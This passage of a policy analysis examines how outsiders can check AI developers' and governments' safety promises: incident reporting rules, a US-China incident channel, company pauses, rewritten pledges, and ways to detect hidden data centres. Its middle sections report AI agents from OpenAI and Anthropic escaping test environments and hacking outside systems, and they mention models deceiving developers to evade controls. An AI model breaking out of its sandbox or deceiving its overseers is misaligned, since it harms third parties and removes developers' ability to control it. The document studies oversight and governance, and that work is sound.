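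| Incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | Incidents that victims or employees make public |

The EU's AI Act requires companies to notify the Commission of large training runs. The notice may come long before release, so it gives the Commission some early warning of a powerful internal model, but it doesn't show when the company's engineers begin using the model.

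### Late reports and missing ones

Everyone can see the date of a public launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its model card, a short account of the model's tests and limits, until about three weeks later. Critics noticed the delay immediately and said the card lacked detail when it came out. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge.

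Google had called the release experimental. American advisers had a similar idea in 1976, when they suggested calling an exercise a movement. Google's label was at least partly true, though, since companies do change their models after an experimental release. The Seoul pledge also set no clear deadline for a model card. SB 53, passed later that year, sets one that applies when a developer gives outsiders a frontier model to use, even if the developer calls the release experimental. But the law exempts access given primarily for developing or evaluating a model. A company could try to describe a preview with millions of users as an evaluation, although it would have trouble convincing a court.

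Lateness alone is weak evidence of bad faith. A company rushing to match a competitor may launch before its safety team has finished writing the report. A company with something to hide would do better to publish a bland report on time, because every day of delay is visible. The case mainly shows that outsiders can enforce a duty tied to a public event just by checking dates.

A developer's staff, its cloud provider and any embedded evaluators may know when the developer starts using a model internally, but everyone else usually learns about it after the model's release, if at all. California could require the release report to give the date internal use began. The Office of Emergency Services could then check whether the company's earlier confidential summaries included the model's risks.

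### The agents that left their test environments

OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) dates the attack to July 2026. OpenAI had disclosed it by 24 August, when *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported on the company's response. The public therefore heard within eight weeks, and possibly much sooner.

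When an AI agent carries out an attack, the developer may find out first if it is monitoring its agents, or the victim may if it is monitoring its servers. Regulators and the public depend on one of them to report it. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's SB 53 did not apply to those attacks, which its author, state senator Scott Wiener, called a mistake. Governor Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53.

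A law on AI accidents could fail to cover this one because of how it defines a critical safety incident. The law lists four kinds. Two of them, theft or alteration of model weights and loss of control of a model, count only if somebody dies or is hurt. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model can break out of a test and into another company's computers without meeting any of these conditions.

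The EU code's wording is broader, since it covers serious cybersecurity breaches that a model leads to. It would also allow only five days to report them. But OpenAI could argue that the AI Act's research exemption meant it didn't have to report to the Commission about a model still being tested.

Other developers soon disclosed incidents of their own, including Anthropic, whose agents had also left test environments and hacked other systems. By 30 September, the Associated Press had compiled a chronology covering OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026). An updated version, ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), describes the other developers as having "jumped on the bandwagon".

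That sequence should change how observers interpret a lack of reported incidents. It is likely that some companies had kept earlier incidents to themselves, or searched their records only after OpenAI's announcement, though all these agents may have happened to misbehave in the same summer, when they had become good enough at hacking to succeed. The lack of reports before July could have meant that such incidents were rare, but it could also have meant that companies weren't looking for them or weren't disclosing them.

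The disclosures are evidence of honesty, and the evidence is stronger when the incident was unlikely to be discovered otherwise. Suppose that admitting an incident does 5 units of damage to a company's reputation, and being caught hiding one does 30. If the incident was an attack on another company that has a 50% chance of tracing it, hiding it does 15 units of damage on average, so even a company that doesn't care about its promises will report it. If the incident stayed inside the company and has only a 5% chance of leaking, hiding it does 1.5 units of damage on average, so the same company will keep quiet.

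These numbers may also overstate what companies lose by disclosing an incident. Disclosing that a model broke into a technology company advertises the model's capabilities, particularly once competitors have made similar disclosures. OpenAI probably gave up more by pausing some of its work afterwards than by announcing the incident.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, also asked California to strengthen it, saying the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Asking takes little effort, and a rule that binds every large developer would disadvantage OpenAI less than acting alone. Still, a company that planned to conceal the next incident would have little reason to want a law that made concealment illegal, unless it expected to avoid being caught.

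### A channel between Washington and Beijing

An AI agent that escapes in one country can attack computers in another. A Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina warns that governments could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company, the Chinese government might have to decide within hours whether the US government was behind it.

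The two governments had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials. The channel ended after the US administration changed, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how it was staffed.

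President Trump and President Xi agreed in May 2026 to start new talks on governing AI. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* cited a Reuters report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) cites China's commerce ministry as saying that the first session took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recounts that Bessent used the meetings before the summit to work on an incident channel, and that American officials announced the plan before the two presidents met.

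On the night of 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a continuing dialogue. China confirmed both the next day. Some people likened the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

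The two announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ in small but awkward ways. The American text refers to "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred name for AI in general, super intelligence, while the Chinese text refers to "AI incidents". The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China promised it "in November 2026", the month also given in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Neither difference is likely to cause a dispute, but two governments that did not agree on a name for the technology probably hadn't written detailed rules for reporting accidents with it.

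On 10 November Bessent described the plans in a speech in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He said that the dialogue should prevent a "misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the governments had agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. He expected the coming summit in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue.

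Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips. The day after the meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he called this a major achievement. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report of his remarks, doesn't mention the incident channel.

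It is unclear whether the promised November dialogue took place. The presidents talked about AI that month, and if that counts, both governments kept their promise. Neither government seems to have announced a separate meeting of officials, who would have to work out how the channel operates. On 23 November, Brookings scheduled a public discussion titled *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

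### How either side could show that it honors the channel

Berkowitz pointed out in September that nobody had explained which incidents would trigger the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The governments still haven't publicly answered these questions, named the offices that will respond, set a deadline for replies, or said whether a company's accident counts if no government system was involved. The Vienna procedure for unusual military activity also left its trigger vague, but its 48-hour deadline let others see when Russia failed to answer in time.

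An observer can learn little from silence unless an event is known to have triggered the duty to notify. A quiet year could mean that there were no serious incidents, that a government concealed them, or that its companies never told it about them. Leaving the last possibility aside, suppose a complying government reports every serious incident and a cheating one reports none. If there was a 10% chance of a serious incident during the year, silence should lower an observer's belief that the government is complying from 50% to 47%. If there was a 90% chance, it should lower that belief to 9%. An observer therefore needs an independent estimate of how often serious incidents happen. The disclosures of 2026 suggest that incidents are not rare at American companies, although most might be too minor to report to another government.

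An honest government may also have nothing to pass on. When SB 53 does apply, a developer has up to 15 days to tell California, and California may forward the report to Washington but doesn't have to. A government that wanted the channel to work in the first hours of a crisis would need to require its own companies to report much faster. Such a rule would be visible, and a government with no interest in reporting would have less reason to pass one.

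As a modest start, each side could set up the notification line properly by naming a staffed office, publishing a list of reportable incidents and running practice alerts. A cheating government could do all of this too, so it would reveal little about intentions. Refusing for months would be more informative, because the preparation takes almost no effort for an honest government.

When a real incident occurs, an alert isn't enough either, because a state that had ordered a cyberattack could use the channel to call it an accident. The receiving side should ask for the details it needs to end the intrusion, such as the addresses the agent is using and the passwords it has stolen. A government whose agent has escaped wants it stopped and loses little by handing these over, while an attacker would be giving up its access. Supplying accurate details within hours is therefore among the few actions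 here that distinguish an accident from an attack.

An early report of an incident that the other side had not noticed would be strong evidence too, because the sender would be admitting a weakness to its main rival when it could probably have kept quiet. But outsiders may never hear of the report, since both governments have reason to keep such exchanges secret. The two governments could jointly publish the number of alerts each year without describing them. California's annual reports of anonymised incident data, due from January 2027, take a similar approach.

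### Notices and the five tests

A dishonest company can publish a release report about as easily as an honest one, so publication alone does little to distinguish them. The report is better evidence when it contains a claim that somebody could later disprove. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it requires a company that redacts a published report to keep the full version for five years, so investigators can consult it later. But the maximum penalty is $1 million, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so fear of a public scandal probably deters lying more than the fine does.

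Outsiders can check the timing of a release report in a minute. They can check an incident report if there is an outside victim, and California also accepts reports from members of the public. Notices of internal use are the hardest to check, and they arrive too slowly. A model may have spent three months writing its successor's code before a quarterly summary reaches California. An agreement meant to cover internal use would need to require notice before staff get general access to a model, and an evaluator inside the company to confirm the date.

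Notices cover undeclared activity only when something goes wrong in public. For example, the first outsiders to learn of a company's secret model may be the owners of a system that the model has broken into.

Honest companies can file most of these notices without much harm to themselves because the sensitive ones are confidential. An incident report may describe a security hole that the company hasn't fixed, and publishing it at once would invite attackers. But confidentiality means the public has to trust the Office of Emergency Services to notice what is missing. Rival governments have no such neutral office to report to. Every alert reveals something to a competitor about the sender's best models, so each side will probably report less than it should until it has seen how the other treats the first few alerts.

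## Delay, spending and restraint when compliance is expensive

A large AI developer can file release reports and give evaluators office space without losing sales. If it does both on time, it may be a company that keeps its promises or one that hasn't yet had a reason to break them. Observers can't tell which until keeping a promise would cut into profits or let a rival pull ahead.

Suppose 98% of compliers and 90% of cheats would keep a promise through a quiet year. If an observer is 50% confident that a company is a complier, seeing it keep the promise for one such year raises that confidence to only 52%. Ten such years would raise it to 70% if each counted as separate evidence, but they hardly do, because a cheat waiting for a worthwhile occasion behaves the same way every year. Now suppose the company would lose its lead by keeping the promise. Honest parties sometimes give way under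 pressure too, so suppose 70% of compliers and 20% of cheats would still keep it. Seeing the company keep its promise through one year like that raises the observer's confidence from 50% to 78%.

Outsiders rarely know how much a company gave up to keep a promise, and a company may take credit for restraint it would have shown anyway. The best-documented tests so far involve promises companies made to the public rather than duties they owed to other signatories, but the temptation to break them was much the same.

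### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, but disbanded the team less than a year later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to the promised amount. Executives gave it far less in the company's quarterly budgets and routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team's share was around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

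The promise was so vague that even this is hard to judge. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% a year, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. On that last reading, the share the New Yorker reported would have been on schedule. But OpenAI weakened this defence by disbanding the team after ten months. It could still have given the computing power to other alignment researchers, but it did not respond to Kahn's questions.

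The shortage of chips, which every team wanted, is a poor excuse for OpenAI breaking its pledge, since nobody needs to promise a share of something plentiful. The pledge would also have become easier to keep, because it covered a fixed amount of computing power. If OpenAI's total grew tenfold over the four years, the promised fifth would shrink to 2% of it. OpenAI gave up in the first year, when keeping the pledge would have taken the largest share of its computing power.

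Another explanation is office politics. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after that, though another said it had existed from the start. OpenAI's quarterly budgets would help settle the matter. The company probably meant its promise at first if the budgets show a substantial allocation that collapsed in November, and probably didn't if they never contained one.

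### Models held back from sale

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available, because the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it offered the model to eleven partners, including Apple and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software first. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

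Anthropic mainly gave up about nine weeks of sales to everyone else. According to mythos.one, a website about the model, by 9 June the public could buy the same underlying model under the name Claude Fable 5, which passed risky questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's revenue was then running at $30 billion a year, so if an earlier general release would have added 10%, which is a guess, the delay cost it roughly $500 million. The credits probably cost it much less than $100 million, because Anthropic sets the price of its own models. They also introduced large customers to a product it would later charge them for. Anthropic probably didn't give up much of its lead, since its risk report says that staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding and generating data.

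Simon Willison, an independent software developer, thought the restriction sounded necessary (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*). Others saw additional motives. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, quotes Richard Whaling, a security researcher who shared the concern about misuse but suspected that Anthropic lacked the chips to serve so large a model to everyone. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of AI, called the project both good brand-building and a responsible safety measure. Anthropic was also thought to be preparing to go public, and according to a report carried by TPI Media Group, awe of its technology would help the share sale.

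Anthropic's stated reason fits the way the restriction ended fairly well, because the public version came with a new safeguard against the danger the company had named. But Anthropic may also have acquired more chips in those nine weeks, in which case Whaling's explanation fits too.

An observer could easily mistake ordinary business for restraint, as a second unreleased model shows. Anthropic disclosed "Model 2" in August but had no plans to release it. The model seemed more powerful than Mythos, and Anthropic's staff also used it heavily. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company said it routinely trains exploratory models that it never intends to sell. That explanation makes its account of Mythos slightly more believable, because a company eager for credit could have presented Model 2 as another act of restraint.

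### OpenAI's pause

After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)).

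Almost any company would have done the first after such a break-in, which OpenAI had taken a week to discover. The second is better evidence, because OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, had already committed it to pause development at that threshold. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety. OpenAI also decided for itself whether Astra had reached the threshold, so it could have treated its early results as inconclusive and carried on. Instead, it stopped because of those results, and by 1 September it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold.

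OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no sum. On 18 August, many Astra jobs were still waiting for secure systems, and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that run restarted on 28 August, but some smaller experiments had still not resumed. A spokesperson told Fortune that the episode had delayed Astra's release by "a certain number of weeks".

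OpenAI also estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. This may be the most informative of the sacrifices, because OpenAI has to keep making it. A pause is temporary, and it may waste less computing power than it seems to, since the freed chips can do other work. If OpenAI used them for permitted experiments, the pause delayed Astra but wasted little computing power.

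However, the spending also benefited OpenAI. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the previous model, and many customers will prefer the safer model. OpenAI could also gain if California required everyone to adopt similar safeguards, as the company was asking it to. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, as saying the expense would fall hardest on smaller competitors and form a "moat" around the companies that could afford it.

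### Anthropic's delays

Outsiders can miss a pause in AI training. In mid-August, Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing its development broadly. About two weeks later, the company revealed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after its own security incidents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Both statements may be true, but nobody outside the company could have seen the pause and corrected the impression the Axios report gave.

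On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to alignment and related projects. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones.

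By Amodei's account, no accident prompted Anthropic to delay training its latest AI model, and no earlier promise seems to have required the delay. It therefore suggests some willingness to lose time for safety, but doesn't show how Anthropic treats a promise it would rather break. The timing also made the delay cheaper. Ortutay (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic had made its stock market debut on 19 November after raising $81 billion. News of a delay a month earlier might have lowered the price of the shares it was about to sell.

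Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. Figures would make that claim easier to assess. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement. This is compatible with Anthropic being sincere. But the smaller a sacrifice is, the more companies would make it even if they didn't intend to keep a harder promise later.

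### Finding the real reason

A company can have several motives at once, and its own records are the best place to look for them. Government orders make motives even harder to identify. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter commentary, reports that on 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models, and observes that outsiders could not easily distinguish the suspension from a voluntary pause.

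| Possible reason | Where it is plausible | Records that would support it | Records that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few chips | The 20% pledge, Mythos | Forecasts of demand above supply | Spare chips, or chips given to less urgent work |
| A product that isn't ready | Anthropic's delay to January | Missed milestones before the announcement | A finished training plan and chips reserved for November |
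| Publicity | Mythos | A marketing plan older than the safety finding | Similar restraint that the company never announced |
| Legal risk or a government order | The pauses after the July hacks | Lawyers' warnings, or the order itself | A decision that predates both |
| A promise kept | Astra | A written threshold, then a test result, then an order to stop | An order to stop that came before the test |

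Outsiders have almost none of these records. An embedded evaluator could read many of them without publishing them, and would mostly need to compare dates. For example, METR's staff at Anthropic might be able to check whether the company had planned to start pretraining in November.

### Rewriting the promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sorted AI models into levels of danger. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026.

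Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer stops to make its models safe while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says Anthropic "cannot commit" to doing the latter alone. Its published safety goals are "not hard commitments", though Anthropic promises to grade itself against them publicly. An executive argued that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", and a board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to bind itself in advance (Semafor).

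In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Many now expect Anthropic to make some effort, but not enough to interfere much with its business.

Anthropic's argument is reasonable, but it was just as reasonable in 2023, when the company also had competitors and made the promise anyway. A company binds itself with a promise because it expects to be tempted to break it later. By Anthropic's own account, the situation it feared had "not yet arisen" when it withdrew the promise, so no one could see whether the company would have kept it.

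Anthropic might have been about to face that test. Six weeks later it announced Mythos, which it considered too dangerous for general release. But the timing is weak evidence, because the old policy's thresholds mainly concerned weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, while Anthropic withheld Mythos over hacking. Internal forecasts from that winter would show whether the company expected to have to pause. California's SB 53 may also have contributed to the change, because it penalises large developers that depart from their published safety frameworks and so gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic says it deals with such laws in separate documents, though, so SB 53 probably explains little of the change.

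Rewriting a promise openly is more honest than quietly breaking it. Anthropic published its new text with a list of changes and its reasons. The public learned that OpenAI had not delivered the computing power it had promised only because people close to the team talked to a reporter. A company that quietly breaks a promise also keeps being trusted to honor it until someone finds out, whereas an open rewrite ends that trust.

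The difference between rewriting a promise and secretly breaking it matters less to anyone who relied on the promise. Suppose a company faced with an expensive promise keeps it 40% of the time, rewrites it 50% of the time and secretly breaks it 10% of the time. If it instead rewrote every promise it would have broken, others would still get what it promised only 40% of the time. They would find out sooner, which helps if they can still act. But a legislator who put off a law for a year because companies were promising to pause can't recover that year.

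Longer notice would help, because Anthropic's policy lets the company publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Anthropic lists three more revisions by 26 May. Requiring a year's notice before a weaker version takes effect would give others time to respond, and under such a rule the 2023 promise would have covered everything Anthropic built in 2026. Compliance with the new policy also needs watching. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a forum post, accuses the company of deploying Mythos without discussing how a much more capable model changes its assessment of the risks, as the policy requires.

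### Would a deposit have held them to it?

None of these companies had handed over a deposit that it would lose by breaking its word. Patell and Guest's escrow remains a proposal. The closest thing to a deposit in these cases was departing employees' vested shares, and it protected OpenAI from criticism. Kahn reports that OpenAI made these employees sign agreements that let it take the shares back if they disparaged the company. Altman said he had been unaware of the clause and that OpenAI had never enforced it. Even so, some of Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their shares, which suggests that people take the threat of losing something they already own seriously even if nobody has ever carried it out.

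A deposit could not have enforced OpenAI's 20% pledge as written, because no arbiter could have determined what the company owed in any given year. A deposit contract would have had to define the total, the schedule and the work that counted, and those definitions might have done more good than the money. The deposit would also have had to be well above what OpenAI gained by keeping the compute for products, since an arbiter might still have failed to prove a breach.

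Anthropic's case shows why the contract has to treat weakening a promise as a breach. Otherwise, the deposit protects nobody, because a company can weaken its promise and then ask for its deposit back.

In the Astra case, OpenAI judged its own model to be "critical" and then paused. If failing to pause would have lost it a $1 billion deposit, it would have had a strong reason to judge the model "high", the next category down. A deposit can therefore make a company's assessment of its own model less trustworthy, unless someone else decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

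### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic has at least put conditional promises in writing. An appendix to the February policy describes two situations in which the company will delay development and deployment as needed. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until it matches their safety. If a single rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar expense, Anthropic will make a significant effort to copy it but won't necessarily delay.

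Anthropic doesn't seem to have invoked either promise to delay. Amodei presented the November postponement as voluntary and unilateral.

Both conditions are hard to meet. In a close race, no company has clear evidence that it is far ahead. The other condition requires strong evidence of safety from every competitor. If there are five and each independently has an 80% chance of providing it, the chance that all of them do is only 33%. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the evidence is good enough, and it concedes that it often won't have enough information. A company that planned to cheat could sign a promise like this, because it could always find a reason to doubt one of its rivals. And if every company waits for proof about the others, none of them will start holding back.

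Conditional promises still answer the objection that led Anthropic to drop its old one, since a company that keeps them doesn't fall behind. They would be more useful with a narrower condition that outsiders could check. For example, Anthropic could promise to delay its next large training run for six weeks if METR confirms that OpenAI is delaying one of its own. METR now works inside both companies, though its current access at OpenAI may be too narrow to confirm a delay. Both companies paused some training in the summer of 2026, but each was responding to its own security incidents, and neither had made its pause depend on the other's.

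The law may make it hard for companies to agree to slow down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic unconditionally only to embedded evaluators. He left limits on the pace of progress to coordination among companies and governments, and called some of that coordination "legally challenging" without government support. If governments removed that obstacle, a company that says it would slow down if its rivals did would have little excuse for refusing to make that promise in a form others could check.

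## Undeclared activity and the limits set by secrecy

A company that promises to slow down only if its rivals also slow down needs to know what those rivals are doing, including what they keep secret. An evaluator embedded in a company can confirm that a disclosed training run has stopped, but not that the company hasn't started another one in an undisclosed data centre.

The same gap affects almost everything that outsiders can watch a party do. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

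1. A party that complies with an agreement has no undeclared activity that the agreement forbids or requires it to report.
2. The actions that outsiders can see, such as filing reports and hosting evaluators, concern activity that the party has declared.
3. Those actions alone therefore cannot establish that the party complies.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. The premise that compliance includes having no forbidden activity elsewhere is hard to deny, at least when an agreement limits what a party may do anywhere. A promise to publish a safety report with every public release is different, because nobody can release a model to the public in secret. The premise that visible actions concern only declared activity is more doubtful. It holds for compute reports, release notices and most evaluations, but satellites, leaks and inspections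 on demand can reveal activity that a party never declared.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can prove that its AI has some ability by demonstrating it, but has no comparable way to prove that no team in the country is working on something forbidden. Counting a scarce input helps somewhat. If a country has bought a million AI chips and inspectors can account for 950,000, a secret project has at most 50,000, provided the purchase figure is right and nobody is making chips in secret.

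### Looking for hidden data centres

"National technical means" are a state's own methods of monitoring other states from outside, of which satellites are the best known. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre has to be before these methods can no longer detect it. The table gives the paper's figures for chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100. The last column is a separate calculation using the chip speed and utilisation from the earlier training-run example.

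| Chips | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Where else such equipment is common | Time to perform 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings | 29 days |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | 289 days |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings | 8 years |

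A site with 10,000 chips stands out because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. The chips need only about 2,000 square metres of space, and 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. The researcher Joshua Clymer's program for finding data centres in satellite images detected every one above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on this single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

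The limit matters more every year as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. A site with 1,000 chips could train it in 80 days, and the site would look much like a supermarket from above. Some proposed agreements would require finding far smaller sites. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt to dangerous AI development, led by the United States and China. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, this would involve monitoring any group of more than 16 H100s, a number that fits in two servers.

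Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but they need permission to fly over a country, and Russia restricted flights even under the Open Skies Treaty. Electricity records can help reveal undeclared data centres because, unlike most buildings, data centres draw nearly the same power day and night. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw steady power, and a state could avoid using the grid. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, while the nuclear reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate a few hundred.

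Sales records can show who owns AI chips, whatever the buildings that house them look like. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A million chips in one place would draw about a gigawatt and be hard to overlook, but they could also be spread across a hundred sites of 10,000 each. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips, although it was looking just for large sites.

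Most of these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide, so a determined cheat would be harder to detect than they suggest. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. A site that large could perform 10^26 operations in 29 days.

New chips are easier to control than existing ones. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of those chips, and three firms make the special memory they need. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory, a cheat would have to rely on what it had hidden before the agreement began. But negotiations give it plenty of time to hide chips. The Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons beyond the Urals before it signed the CFE Treaty.

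### People who know

A hidden data centre needs people to build and run it, and any of them might reveal it. For years after the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme from the inspectors sent to dismantle it. The programme came to light only because a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein defected after a family quarrel, as Coe and Vaynman (2019) recount in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*.

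Baker and colleagues describe a formal whistleblower programme that would depend less on luck. Employees could confidentially read some of what their employer had declared, so they would notice if a project was missing. Regular in-person meetings with the verifiers would make it harder for a government to silence employees, who could also report anonymously for a reward. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also includes whistleblower protections among possible checks, and warns that self-reporting doesn't remove the need for outside oversight.

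The number of people who know about a secret project strongly affects the chance that someone reports it. Suppose each person independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one person does so that year is 95% with 300 people and 18% with 20. A state would also pick people who are unlikely to talk and watch them. Baker and colleagues add that AI may reduce the number of people a project needs. Whistleblowers are therefore probably a greater threat to a state that cheats now than they will be in a few years.

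Intelligence agencies recruit informants too, and they don't need the other side's cooperation. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies. But an agency that reveals its evidence may also reveal the spy or intercepted phone line that produced it. Harack and colleagues call this the disclosure dilemma. As a result, a government may be sure that a rival is cheating but unable to show anyone the evidence.

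### Where to send the inspectors

Inspectors can follow up a suspicion if the agreement lets them choose which sites to visit. Suppose a country has declared 40 data centres, one of them is in breach, and the agreement allows three inspections a year, with inspectors always recognising a breach when they visit the right site. If they pick three different sites at random, they have a 7.5% chance of finding the breach (3 in 40). If a satellite image or an informant correctly narrows the search to six sites, they have a 50% chance (3 in 6). Without that information, they would have to visit 20 sites to have the same chance.

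An observer who starts out 50% confident that the country is complying should be only 52% confident after three random inspections find nothing. If outside information guided the inspections, the observer should be 67% confident.

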